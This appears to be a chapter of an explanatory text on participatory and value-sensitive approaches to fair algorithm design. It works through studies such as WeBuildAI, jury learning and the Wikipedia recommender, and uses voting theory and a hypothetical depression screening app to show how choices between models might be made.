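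These early projects mostly helped unions respond to technology that other people had designed. In the early 1980s, the Nordic graphic workers' unions went further and started UTOPIA, a project to design computer tools for newspaper production. In *Co-operative Design*, Sjögren and Sundblad describe it as an ambitious continuation of the 1970s work.

In *Scandinavian Design*, Ehn traces the approach to a commitment to industrial democracy, the idea that workers should help run their workplaces. Workers also had some power to insist on this, because a national agreement described in *Bringing Design to Software* gave unions the right to take part in decisions about designing and introducing workplace technology. Users of a phone app rarely have a union or such a right, so a company that invites them to a workshop can usually ignore their advice.

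### Consultation and shared decisions

*Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, 2025) describes four levels of user involvement. The examples in the table apply them to the depression screening app.

| Level | What users can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Give opinions | Students tell the team which errors worry them |
| Involvement | Contribute to some decisions | Students comment on the three models before the team picks one |
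| Participation | Guide the process and help set its agenda | Students decide which groups the team should compare |
| Co-production | Have an equal say in goals and results | Students and engineers must agree on a model before launch |

Companies that build recommender systems, which suggest songs or products, for example, often stay at the first level. Their designers think of an improvement, show different versions to different users and compare how often people click or buy. Users affect the result only by reacting to options that someone else designed. Ekstrand and colleagues want users to share control of the whole process, including the decisions about whether to build a system at all and whether it is ready to launch. They still want designers to do more than take notes, because designers know what is technically possible and what side effects an idea may have.

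Participatory design is mainly about who makes the decisions, while *value-sensitive design* is about which values a system serves or damages. Designers who use it identify whose values are at stake, study what those people care about, and examine how technical choices affect them. They can do all this and still make the final decision themselves.

### Asking about values before building

*Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2018) draws on both traditions. Its method has five steps: find out what stakeholders value, build prototypes, agree on how to work with the community, launch and refine the algorithm, and evaluate it. Stakeholders include anyone who uses the algorithm or is affected by its results.

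The researchers tried the method on Wikipedia, where volunteers form groups called WikiProjects to improve articles on topics such as medicine or military history. There were once about 2,157 of these groups, but only 506 were active in July 2017. The researchers wanted to build an algorithm that would suggest new members.

The researchers first posted questions on WikiProject discussion pages, and 59 members of 17 projects replied. Organisers tended to prefer experienced editors, who already knew Wikipedia's rules. But Wikipedia as a whole also needed to keep its beginners, because its number of active editors was falling. Beginners also had the most to gain from a mentor. The researchers therefore had to decide which kind of newcomer the algorithm should put first.

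The researchers decided to favour neither beginners nor more experienced editors. The algorithm ranked people with 5 to 99 edits separately from people with 100 to 999, because a single ranking might have left the beginners at the bottom. The researchers also decided against sending invitations automatically, since one organiser did not want to "coldly spam invites by algorithm". Organisers received a table of about 12 candidates at a time, with details of their editing and a reason for each suggestion. They rated the candidates and chose whom to invite.

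The researchers changed the algorithm in response to organisers' feedback. Some of the editors it first suggested had a history of vandalism, so the researchers filtered out anyone Wikipedia had blocked, banned or warned. They raised the number of relevant edits a candidate needed and rewrote the explanations. They also removed a method that looked for people who had exchanged messages with current members, because organisers found it confusing. Earlier research had found that such connections predicted who would become a good contributor, so removing the method may have made the algorithm worse at finding them.

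Over six months, 16 organisers received 385 suggestions and sent 100 invitations. They rated beginners and experienced newcomers almost equally (2.88 and 2.85 out of 5) and invited them at similar rates (32% and 34%). The invitation rates probably leave out suggestions that nobody rated, because 100 invitations from 385 suggestions is only 26%.

Beginners got an equal share of the invitations but benefited less from them. Among experienced newcomers who received an organiser's invitation, edits to the project's articles fell by 19% in the following week, compared with 62% among similar people who received nothing. For beginners, an invitation made no detectable difference. One beginner replied that they couldn't find the project's page. Zhu and colleagues suggest sending beginners to a help forum before asking them to join a project.

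Even the benefit for experienced newcomers is uncertain, because organisers may have invited the most promising people. A standard invitation that the researchers sent to randomly chosen candidates had no significant effect. The researchers also surveyed only the organisers and relied on earlier studies to learn what newcomers wanted, so newcomers had little say in the original design.

### Letting the public rule options out

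A team that knows what people value still has to make many technical decisions, some of which affect whom the model serves. In *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input*, Simson, Draxler and colleagues (2025) asked the public about eight such decisions. Their hypothetical system would use survey data to predict which low-income Americans have public health insurance. If it wrongly predicted that people in a community were insured, that community might miss an information campaign.

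Four of the decisions were about building the model.

| Decision | Number of options |
|---|---|
| Which of nine racial and ethnic groups to keep in the training data | 511 |
| Whether to use race, sex, both or neither as inputs | 4 |
| How to group people's incomes, if at all | 4 |
| Whether to use a simple or a complex model | 2 |

Together these allow 511 × 4 × 4 × 2 = 16,352 different models. The other four decisions were about testing, such as which measure of fairness to use and whether to compare all racial groups with one another or only the majority with everyone else. They allow 48 ways of judging each model.

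The researchers recruited people through a music website that runs scientific studies. Visitors guessed whether short pieces of music were made by AI, then read a plain description of each decision and chose among the options. They could also suggest another option, skip the question or say they didn't understand it. 517 people from around the world answered at least some of the questions.

About half chose to keep every racial group in the training data. A team that treated that answer as binding would have only 32 models left to consider. Simson and colleagues recommend using public input this way, with people ruling out what they find unacceptable and developers choosing from what remains.

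But the second most popular answer was to train only on data from white people, which could make the model unreliable for everyone else. The researchers suspect that their introduction to the question may have encouraged this answer. They included harmful options on purpose because engineers often exclude minority groups, but they advise real projects not to offer such options.

Survey respondents split almost evenly between two measures of fairness. One compares the share of insured people whom the model finds in each group, and the other compares how often its predictions that someone is insured are correct. The survey could not settle the disagreement, and the researchers kept both measures.

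The most popular model was the complex type, used everyone's data, included race and sex as inputs and left incomes unadjusted. When the researchers trained all 16,352 models, this one came close to the best trade-offs between accuracy and equal treatment. That is encouraging, because participants had seen only verbal descriptions of the models, not their results. However, many people left questions blank, and nobody's insurance depended on the answers.

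### Letting people define fairness

Participants in that survey could pick only from measures that experts had chosen. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people without AI training to create their own criteria for a model that rates loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. Each session lasted about 95 minutes.

Participants first saw sample applicants, the information the model used about them, and how much weight it gave each item. They described in their own words what fairness meant to them. The researchers then explained eight standard measures as examples, and participants used an on-screen tool to turn their ideas into tests. They chose which groups to protect, what to compare, and how much unfairness to tolerate, usually between 0% and 20%. If participants couldn't express an idea with the tool, a researcher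 wrote code for it on the spot. Participants then saw how the model scored on their tests.

They created 47 criteria.

| Type of criterion | Number |
|---|---|
| One of the standard measures | 15 |
| Two or three standard measures combined | 8 |
| A new measure of the model's results | 6 |
| A rule about how the model may use information | 18 |

Luo and colleagues count the last three types, 32 criteria in all, as self-defined, which is generous. Eight of the 32 only require the model to pass several standard tests at once. Three of the six "new" measures are the false negative rate, which experts use routinely, although the researchers had not shown it to participants. Ten of the 18 rules leave out information such as gender, which is also a familiar idea. Only the other 11 criteria go further. One of them includes gender and age in the model's inputs but requires the model to give them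 no weight and to give credit history the most weight.

But participants were also inventive when they used standard measures. Of those 15 criteria, 13 protected people based on something other than age or gender. One participant wanted unskilled workers with good credit to have the same chance of a good rating as other workers with good credit. Others wanted to protect people with more than two dependants, or people over 65 as well as those under 25. Experts who checked only the usual attributes would have missed these groups.

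The rules that leave information out need more care. In the diabetes example, a model that ignored race made worse decisions for both minority and white patients. A team could show participants each group's errors with and without a piece of information before asking whether to ban it. Some might still want the ban because they object to any use of gender or race, but they would know how many more errors it would cause.

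The study was small, and the researchers recruited participants through one university's notices and social media. It shows that people without training can write precise tests if they get enough help, but the loan model stayed the same.

### Showing people the trade-offs

Once a team has agreed on its goals, it can train a range of models and let people compare them. *Keeping Designers in the Loop* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) describes a display for this, which uses ProPublica's data on criminal defendants. One control sets how readily the program predicts that someone will reoffend. Another moves along a curve of models, from the fewest errors to the smallest gap between Black and white defendants, or between men and women. As the user moves the controls, the display updates the number of correct and incorrect predictions. One version shows each defendant as a coloured dot, and the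 other gives the same results in text.

At one setting, reducing the gap between Black and white defendants from 158 people to 21 raised the number of errors from 1,253 to 1,651. If those figures cover all 3,000 defendants in the dataset, the most equal model was wrong 55% of the time, making it less accurate than a coin toss. A display like this should include a simple benchmark so people can tell when an option is useless.

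Yu and colleagues showed counts rather than rates because counts are easier to understand, and they made the groups the same size. The screening app's groups differ in size, so counts could badly mislead people choosing a model for it. Model 1 makes 80 errors in A and 60 in B, so it might seem to serve B better, although B's error rate is three times as high as A's.

In an online experiment, 286 people who passed the attention check answered questions about the program with or without a display. Two of the questions were about trade-offs.

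| Display | People | Trade-off answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 107 | 37% |
| Dots | 93 | 56% |
| Text | 86 | 66% |

Both displays helped, and the difference between them could be due to chance. People without a display rated their own understanding about as highly as people with one did, so a team can't rely on users to notice when they have misunderstood a trade-off.

Participants who used a display then picked the model that best matched their values. About 22% chose the smallest gap between groups, 17% chose the fewest errors, and the rest chose something in between. On the other control, 29% chose the setting with the fewest errors overall. Of the rest, more people preferred to reduce false negatives than false positives. They would detain more people who would not reoffend in order to release fewer who would. (The paper's own explanation has this the wrong way round.)

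Seeing the options also led about 22% of people to trust the program more and 25% to trust it less. One person became suspicious because the controls seemed able to produce almost any result a researcher wanted. That is a reasonable worry about any model whose makers don't explain how they chose its settings.

The researchers also interviewed six experts on criminal justice, who quickly learned to use the display. One said that it makes the trade-off clear "but it cannot help with the normative questions". Despite the paper's title, the researchers did not test the display on designers. They also left open how to combine many people's choices into one decision, though a team might vote.

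### Watching what happens after launch

A priority can have unexpected effects once people start using a system. For *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026), Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues worked with Kiva, an American nonprofit whose website lets people lend, often $25 at a time, to borrowers around the world. Its recommender system helps decide which loans each lender sees, so promoting one borrower can take attention away from another.

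Nine Kiva employees from five departments took part in three workshops, each with two one-hour sessions. They considered what Kiva should show a new lender who searches for loans, and what it should recommend by email to an existing lender. For each situation, they listed everything that could affect fairness and picked the three most important factors. They then discussed how prioritising each factor would affect borrowers, lenders and the local organisations that arrange the loans, and described the search results or email they would want.

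Several conflicts came up in the discussions. One employee suggested rotating loans through the most visible positions, the way a farmers' market moves vendors between stalls. Another feared "playing God" by telling lenders which loans deserved their money. Recommending loans similar to a lender's past choices might bring the lender back and raise more money for borrowers, but it could also hide other kinds of borrowers. A clear photograph of a smiling face might attract a lender for reasons unrelated to the borrower's need.

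Participants in each workshop agreed on three signs of fairness to monitor. The most popular were how many people become regular lenders and how often loans get funded when they are close to their deadline or target. Participants found it much harder to judge fairness overall, because nobody could predict how improving one figure would affect the others. One participant proposed an experiment in which Kiva would give each factor a weight, watch the results and adjust.

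No lenders or borrowers took part in the workshops. That matters because more regular lenders could bring in more money overall while the same kinds of borrowers kept missing out. Kiva would also need to track how often different groups of borrowers get their loans funded, as Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues recommend. The workshops did not themselves change the recommender, but the researchers plan to show such figures on a dashboard for staff. They hope staff will then ask who is responsible for making a change, how to make it and when to reassess it.

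### Writing the decision down

Designers can answer those questions in a short record so that people outside the team can challenge the decision. The table shows an invented example for the screening app.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Groups considered | A (800 users) and B (200 users). Too few disabled students took part to measure their error rate. |
| Errors in each group | Model 1: 80 in A (10%) and 60 in B (30%). Model 2: 112 in A (14%) and 40 in B (20%). Model 3: 176 in A (22%) and 44 in B (22%). Missed cases and false alarms count equally. |
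| Option chosen | Model 2 |
| Who chose it | The head of the counselling service, after hearing from six students in each group |
| Reason | A wrong result does about twice as much harm in B, where fewer students have a therapist. |
| Next review | At the end of term, or sooner if B's error rate reaches 26% |

If the record includes the rejected models' errors, students in A can see that the team accepted 32 more errors in their group to prevent 20 in B. They could not tell this from Model 2's errors alone.

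The entry on who chose should separate the people who advised from those who had the power to decide. In this example, the students advised, and the head of counselling could have overruled all 12 of them. If the students could have blocked the launch, the record should include that.

The date and the 26% limit stop the decision from becoming permanent by default. With only 200 users in B, chance could easily move the measured error rate by 3 percentage points, so a rise from 20% to 23% would be weak evidence of a problem. A rise to 26% would be stronger evidence. To measure the error rate, the team would have to ask users to fill in the depression questionnaire again, and should plan for that before launch.

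Critics can test a specific reason. Suppose a later survey finds that a wrong result does only 1.3 times as much harm in B as in A. Model 1 does less harm than Model 2 at any figure below 1.6, so the team would have to switch to Model 1 or give a different reason for keeping Model 2. If the team had recorded only that Model 2 was "the fairest option", no one would have had to reconsider the choice after the survey.

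## How can many people's judgments be turned into one rule?

To turn many people's judgments into one rule, a team has to find out what each person would choose and then combine the answers, usually by voting or averaging. Both steps can change the rule. People may answer differently when a question is reworded, and a majority vote can leave a small group with a system that serves it badly.

### Disagreement at a food charity

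412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from shops and caterers. Its staff choose a recipient for each donation, such as a food pantry or a shelter, and a volunteer drives the food there. In *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services*, Lee, Kim and Lizarondo (2017) asked people connected with the charity what a fair choice would be, offering three rules as a starting point: send the food to the nearest organisation, give every organisation an equal chance, or give needier organisations a better chance.

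| Group | People listed | What they thought fair |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 5 | Three chose equal chances, one chose need and one chose distance |
| Donors | 4 | Distance and need; none preferred equal chances |
| Recipient organisations | 5 | Most chose need at first, but three refused to rank the factors that define it |
| Clients of a food pantry | 5 | All chose need |
| The charity's manager | 1 | A mixture of distance and need |

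People's circumstances partly explain the split. One volunteer liked short trips because they took less time and helped her own neighbourhood. Another, who delivered to Black communities far from most donors, objected that the nearest-first rule would exclude those communities again. One of the recipients who refused to rank needs could not say whether ten years of hunger mattered more than ten weeks.

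### Letting models vote

Two years later, in *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues built an algorithm to combine such views for the same charity. The study had 23 participants: three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (one of them a couple who answered together) and six donors. Fifteen completed every individual session over a year.

Participants looked at pairs of imaginary recipients and chose which should get a donation. The recipients differed in travel time, local poverty, number of clients, weeks since their last donation and a few other factors. After 40 to 50 choices, a program estimated how much each factor mattered to that person:

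score = β₁ × travel time + β₂ × poverty rate + β₃ × weeks since last donation + …

It looked for values of β that gave higher scores to the recipients the person had chosen. Because people are not perfectly consistent, it treated each choice as a comparison of two scores with random noise added.

Fifteen participants also wrote their own rule by assigning points to each factor. They then saw graphs of their written rule and the model fitted to their choices, without being told which was which, and picked the one that better matched their beliefs. Ten picked the fitted model and five picked their written rule. One man kept his rule although it predicted only 76% of his answers to new questions, against 90% for the fitted model. He thought policy should come from principles rather than case-by-case decisions.

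The two methods could also bring out different priorities in the same person. A staff member's written rule favoured poorer areas, while her choices between pairs gave more weight to travel time. She kept the model fitted to her choices because she thought it reflected what mattered in practice. Using only one method would not have revealed the conflict.

For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the available recipients. The system combines these rankings by *Borda count*. If there are *m* recipients, each ranking gives *m* − 1 points to the recipient in first place, *m* − 2 to the second and so on down to zero. The recipients are then ordered by their total points, and a staff member makes the final choice from the top 12.

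The participants' models had unequal votes. Lee and colleagues set the weights by asking participants how much influence each group should have and averaging the answers. The last column below shows each group's votes per member.

| Group | Participants | Votes out of 100 | Votes per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3 | 46 | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24 | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19 | 3.2 |
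| Donors | 6 | 11 | 1.8 |

Thirteen of the 15 people who answered gave staff the most influence, because staff run the service and know all of it. Donors received the least, even from most donors, because their involvement ends when the food leaves the building. As a result, one staff member's model counted about five times as much as one from a recipient organisation. The people who eat the food had no models.

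### Did the result help?

The researchers ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations and compared its first choices with the choices staff had made. The Gini index in the table measures inequality in the number of donations each organisation received. It is 0 if all organisations receive the same number and 100 if one receives all the donations.

| | Staff | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
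| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that got least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the areas served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread donations more evenly, sent more to poor areas and shortened the typical trip, so the staff's choices were not on the trade-off frontier, at least by these measures. Busy staff often picked organisations they happened to remember, so almost any systematic ranking might have done better. Lee and colleagues did not test a formula written by one staff member, or a version with equal votes, so the improvement may have had little to do with voting. The simulation also could not show whether volunteers would have accepted the trips.

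All participants said that the charity's openness to different groups made the algorithm seem fairer and raised their trust in it. Staff learned that volunteers cared less about travel time than they had assumed. However, one volunteer discovered that staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food, which mattered most to her. She still called the algorithm fair, but she trusted the charity less. Seven participants wanted to see each group's favourite recipient, because the top 12 often included none of these favourites. This can happen because Borda count favours options that many people find acceptable over options that a few people love.

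### Asking for a priority weight

A team could use a similar method to find out how much weight people would give to errors in group B of the depression screening app. Switching from Model 1 to Model 2 prevents 20 errors in B but adds 32 in A. The team could ask each person, "How many extra errors in A would you accept to prevent 20 in B?" Dividing the answer by 20 gives that person's priority weight.

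| Most extra errors accepted in A | Priority weight | Model preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | Model 1 |
| 20 | 1 | Model 1 |
| 32 | 1.6 | Either |
| 40 | 2 | Model 2 |
| 100 | 5 | Model 2 |

Many people find it hard to name a number, so the team could offer a series of choices. If someone accepts 20 extra errors but not 40, the team could next ask about 30. Someone who accepts 30 has a weight between 1.5 and 2. To choose between Models 1 and 2, though, the team only needs to ask about 32.

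The question should specify how much harm an error does in each group. Otherwise, someone might answer 40 because they believe students in B have fewer therapists, and the team might then count that harm twice. The team can also ask the question in reverse. A person with a weight of 2 should accept up to 16 extra errors in B to prevent 32 in A. If they refuse, they may just dislike taking a benefit from whoever already has it.

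The team must then combine the answers. Suppose five people would accept 10, 20, 30, 40 and 200 extra errors. The mean is 60, which gives a weight of 3 and favours Model 2. The median is 30, which gives a weight of 1.5 and favours Model 1. The mean reflects how strongly people feel, but one person can change it a lot by exaggerating. The median is much harder to manipulate, but it would still be 30 if the last person had answered 41 instead of 200.

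### Surveys about health

Health economists have asked the public similar questions about how to trade total health against equality. In *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England* (2017), Robson and colleagues surveyed 246 people about health gains for the richest and poorest fifths of the population. The median answer implied a value of 10.95 for *ε*, the number that sets aversion to inequality in Atkinson's formula. If the poorest fifth can expect 62 years of healthy life and the richest fifth 74, an extra year for the poorest counts

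(74 / 62)^10.95 ≈ 6.9

times as much as one for the richest.

A designer can't simply use 10.95 for the screening app, because the value at which Model 2 overtakes Model 1 depends on the scale used to measure welfare. That value was about 2.9 on the earlier scale of one minus the error rate, but it would be about 14 on a scale of four minus the error rate. The English answer would therefore favour Model 2 on the first scale and Model 1 on the second.

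The wording and setting of these surveys also affect people's answers. In *How Robust Are Value Judgments of Health Inequality Aversion?* (2017), Ali and colleagues surveyed 52 people in discussion groups and 83 online. The median person was averse to inequality in every version. But the share with extreme views fell by 19 percentage points when the question described a specific health programme instead of an abstract one. It was also 11 to 21 points lower online than in the discussion groups. Making the health gains small and realistic made little difference.

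Some people in such surveys seem willing to give up any amount of total health to narrow the gap. In *E-learning and health inequality aversion* (2018), Cookson and colleagues tested whether a video presenting rival views or a spreadsheet showing the trade-offs implied by people's answers would help them understand what that means. Both greatly reduced the share of people who put equality above everything else, although the median answer still showed strong aversion to inequality. A team asking about the screening app could use similar aids, so that someone who says they would accept any number of extra errors in A sees that this could include an app that is wrong about everyone in A.

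### Including people's views on inequality in the goal

Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe, in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation* (2024), propose letting people influence the goal itself. Their theory is about dividing goods. Normally a designer asks how much each item is worth to each person, then maximises the total. They would also ask how much each person minds having less than others (*α*) and having more than others (*β*). A person's overall value is then

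v = u − α × (average shortfall) − β × (average lead),

where *u* is what the items are worth to that person. The shortfall and lead compare this with what other people's items are worth to them, averaged over everyone else. The designer maximises the sum of *v*.

Suppose two students, Ana and Ben, could share ten hours of tutoring. Each hour is worth 1 point to Ana and 0.9 to Ben, and *α* and *β* are 0.1 for both. The usual method gives Ana all ten hours because that produces the most points.

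| | Ana's points | Ben's points | Total points | Total after subtracting for inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten hours to Ana | 10 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| About 4.7 hours to Ana and 5.3 to Ben | 4.7 | 4.7 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

Even a mild dislike of inequality changes the decision here, and total points fall by only 5%. If an hour were worth less than about 0.67 points to Ben, Ana would still get all ten hours.

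Shirali and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the share of the total benefit that is lost grows roughly in proportion to people's aversion to inequality, regardless of how many people take part. But one person's benefit can fall, at worst, almost to 1/*n* of what it was, where *n* is the number of people. This can happen when everyone wants the same things and one person had been getting nearly all of them because of a tiny difference in value.

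The method works only if people's dislike of inequality fits the formula and one person's points mean the same as another's. The researchers mostly study values of *α* and *β* below one half, which rules out levelling down because the best-off person's loss of a point then outweighs the reduction in inequality. They also assume that people can state these numbers, and suggest estimating them from partial rankings if people can't. They did not test this on anyone.

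People must also answer honestly, but Ben would benefit from exaggerating how much he minds being behind. The researchers discuss charging people according to how their answers affect others, which can make honesty their best strategy, but a university could hardly charge students for their opinions on a depression app. The method also has a moral problem, because it does more for one of two equally badly off students if that student resents being badly off more.

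### Choosing a jury

A designer can choose whose judgments a model imitates instead of asking people what the goal should be. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea to software that detects toxic comments online. People often disagree about what is toxic, and developers usually keep only the majority's answer for training, so the minority's view is lost.

Their system learns to predict how each person who labelled the data would judge a new comment. The designer then sets the makeup of an imaginary jury, such as six women and six men, or four Black jurors out of 12. The system draws many juries with this makeup, predicts each juror's answer and reports the verdict of the median jury. The designer can give different groups more seats for different topics, and can ask for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a decision.

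The researchers used 107,620 comments, each rated from 0 to 4 by five people. An ordinary model's predictions were off by an average of 1.12 points for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters. Jury learning reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.62. The researchers also asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and could analyse 16 of the designs. These gave non-white people a share of seats 2.9 times their share of the original data. The new juries changed 14% of the classifications.

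Giving a group a few more seats may not change the jury's verdict, however. Suppose jurors in A have a 20% chance of calling a certain comment toxic and jurors in B have a 90% chance. If B has two of the 12 seats, the expected number of "toxic" votes is 10 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8. With five seats it is 5.9, still less than half. It passes half only when B has six seats, which bring it to 6.6. A designer who reports only the jury's make-up can therefore mislead readers about B's influence.

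*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) classifies jury learning as a method concerned with who should have the authority to decide, and contrasts this with treating people's answers as evidence of what is true. In the screening app, a jury of students could reasonably decide how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm, but it has no authority to decide whether another student is depressed.

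Later systems have made this kind of prediction more efficient and extended it to chat assistants. The system in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) predicted people's ratings at least as well as jury learning and trained about twice as fast. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026), an assistant drafts several answers, and a jury of small models, each representing one person, votes on which to give. New jurors are easy to add, and older ones can drop out after a set time so that the jury keeps up with changes in people's values.

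Freedman tested the system on imaginary people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, whose values she specified. Four voting rules picked the same answer in seven of nine cases when all the jurors came from one century, but in only one of three when the jury mixed centuries. On a question about gender equality, for example, Borda count usually picked a different answer from a simple count of first choices. The choice of voting rule can therefore matter most when people's values differ widely, though a test with three questions and invented voters is too limited to show how often.

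### When the majority wins

Suppose all 1,000 users of the screening app rank the three models by the error rate in their own group. Everyone in A ranks them 1, 2, 3, and everyone in B ranks them 2, 3, 1.

| Voting method | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | 800 | 200 | 0 |
| Borda points | 1,600 | 1,200 | 200 |

Model 1 wins either way, and B keeps its 30% error rate. If errors in B do twice as much harm as errors in A, Model 2 does less harm overall, so this is the wrong result even for a utilitarian. Votes count how many people prefer each model, but not how much they stand to lose. The result would be different if people voted on principle. In a simple choice between Models 1 and 2, B would need the support of 301 people in A to win.

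The team could also give B more votes. If B has 40% of them, Borda count gives Model 1 60 × 2 = 120 points per 100 votes and Model 2 60 + 40 × 2 = 140, so Model 2 wins. But if someone removes Model 3 from the ballot because it is worse than Model 2 for both groups, Model 1 beats Model 2 by 60 to 40. Removing an option that nobody ranked first has changed the winner, so whoever writes the ballot has some control over the result.

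### What Arrow's theorem means here

In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that problems of this kind can't be avoided entirely. Arrow considered rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking, and set four conditions:

- The rule must work whatever rankings people submit.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so must the group.
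- The group's ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences may always decide the result.

No rule meets all four. Borda count fails the third, as removing Model 3 showed. Majority votes between pairs of options can fail to produce a consistent ranking. Suppose a third of voters rank the models 1, 2, 3, another third 2, 3, 1, and the rest 3, 1, 2. Two-thirds then prefer Model 1 to Model 2, two-thirds prefer Model 2 to Model 3, and two-thirds prefer Model 3 to Model 1.

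Some group decisions are not arbitrary, even given the theorem. If options lie along a line and people prefer those closer to their own ideal, majority voting produces no such cycle, and the median voter's favourite beats every alternative. A choice of priority weight may well fit this pattern. The theorem also covers only rules that use rankings. A team that compares how much harm each model does uses more information, but it must then defend how it compares one person's harm with another's.

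B still loses by 800 votes to 200 when only two models are on the ballot. Majority rule meets all four of Arrow's conditions in that case, so his theorem doesn't explain the loss either.

### Protecting a small group

A team can reserve extra votes for a badly served group, as the 40% share did for B. If only first choices count, B would need more than half the votes to be sure of winning. With that majority, B could impose large losses on A for tiny gains, for example by choosing the fourth model described earlier, which spares one person in B but harms 40 in A.

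When there are many decisions to make, each group can instead decide some of them. If the team makes five improvements a year, B could choose one, since it has a fifth of the users. The food charity's algorithm could spread its benefits over time in a similar way, because it considered how long each organisation had waited for a donation. This approach helps less when a team has to choose one model and keep it for years.

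A guaranteed minimum works better for a single choice. If the team rules out any model with an error rate above 25% in either group, only Models 2 and 3 remain, and everyone in both groups would vote for Model 2. But the majority must not control the limit. If users could vote on it, people in A would have a reason to raise it to 30% and bring back Model 1.

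## Who should be asked, and does their answer settle the matter?

People disagree about which users a system should favour, and their answers change with the situation and with what they know about it. A team therefore influences the result by deciding whom to ask and what to tell them. Even a well-chosen group can make a bad decision, so the team also needs to limit what participants may choose.

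### How much the answers vary

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a program to help hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. For *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021) interviewed 12 people about a similar program, using synthetic data. Four were parents and eight were social work students, five of whom had experience as social workers. In sessions of about 90 minutes, the participants compared cases and explored how the program's accuracy varied between groups.

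The researchers asked whether three rules were appropriate for each of five attributes: the child's age and gender, the family's race and use of public assistance, and the suspected abuser's gender. That gave 60 answers about each rule.

| Rule | Answers in favour |
|---|---|
| Give every group the same false positive and false negative rates | 40 (67%) |
| Flag the same share of every group as high-risk | 26 (43%) |
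| Ignore the attribute | 25 (42%) |

Despite the support for equal error rates, participants disagreed about how to reach them. Several refused to lower any group's accuracy, but one parent would have accepted this to make the groups equal. Another participant wanted higher accuracy for larger groups, so that the program would help as many children as possible, but also wanted to favour whichever group suffered the most abuse. For the depression screening app, the parent's view could justify Model 3, which has equal error rates, while a preference for larger groups would support Model 1.

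Some of the disagreement arose because people interpreted the questions differently, so two people with the same view could give opposite answers. When asked whether a fair program should treat groups equally in some respect, some people considered whether equality would be enough to make the program fair. Others considered whether a program could be fair without equality, or whether anyone should force a program to achieve it.

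Webb, Davoust and colleagues, in *A Responsive Engagement Approach to Promote the Development of 'Fairer' Algorithms*, gave people a choice of five ways to assign 48 students to 48 places on optional courses. Each student had rated every course from 1 to 7. One method let the students with the best grades choose first. A second maximised total satisfaction, and a third made the least satisfied student as satisfied as possible. The other two were versions of the second and third that gave some weight to grades.

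The researchers collected 106 sets of answers, 72 from an online questionnaire and 34 from focus groups in Austria and the UK. About 77% of choices went to the two methods that guaranteed every student a minimum, and 17% to the two that maximised the total. People in the veil-of-ignorance experiments also tended to favour the worst off. But when the places were in medical specialisms, which would shape the students' careers, many participants wanted to give more priority to high grades, some out of concern for patients' safety.

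Where people lived also seemed to matter. Most participants in the Austrian focus groups opposed using grades and connected this to their school system's principle of leaving no one behind. No group reached agreement, even after long discussions. Webb and colleagues advise against applying answers about one situation to another, so the 77% does not show support for Model 2.

### Politics, race and what people know

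In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) asked directly about putting disadvantaged groups first. In two experiments, 1,193 US residents read about a program that advised employers on whom to interview or courts on whom to release on bail. In three versions, the program favoured historically marginalised groups, favoured historically privileged groups or treated similar people alike. A fourth version did not say how the program treated different groups.

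People of all political views and racial groups approved of programs that treat similar people alike and disapproved of programs that favour the privileged, but they split over programs that favour the marginalised. In the hiring experiment, more liberal participants trusted and supported such programs more. In the bail experiment, non-white participants rated them more highly than white participants did. These divisions were small, accounting for roughly 2% to 3% of the variation in ratings, compared with 14% to 24% for the type of program.

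Participants also had different groups in mind. When asked an open-ended question about which groups were historically marginalised, 82% mentioned racial minorities, but only 16% mentioned people with low incomes. Participants who didn't mention a group may still consider it marginalised. Two people who both want to put "marginalised users" first may therefore want different models, so a team should name the groups in its questions.

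In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested how background information affects people's judgments by asking participants to rate the fairness of imaginary cancer detectors. In one question, a detector trained only on Race A patients was right 88% of the time, and one trained only on Race B patients was right 78%. The hospital could then use one of three shared detectors.

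| Option | Accuracy for Race A | Accuracy for Race B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 88% |
| 2 | 83% | 83% |
| 3 | 88% | 78% |

People preferred equal accuracy when they knew nothing about the separate detectors or knew they were equally accurate. When the separate detectors differed in accuracy, people on average rated the option that kept the difference as fairest.

That result is strange because Option 1 detects cancer better in Race B and equally well in Race A, so nobody would gain from Option 3. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants treated the separate detectors' accuracy as a starting point and judged each option against it. Some may also have doubted that Option 1 was possible. The preference for Option 3 over Option 1 was often too weak to rule out chance, and the 85 participants were mostly young people with some technical knowledge. Still, a team that asked only "Which is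 fairest?" could end up with a model that is worse for one group and better for nobody, so it should also ask which option people would choose.

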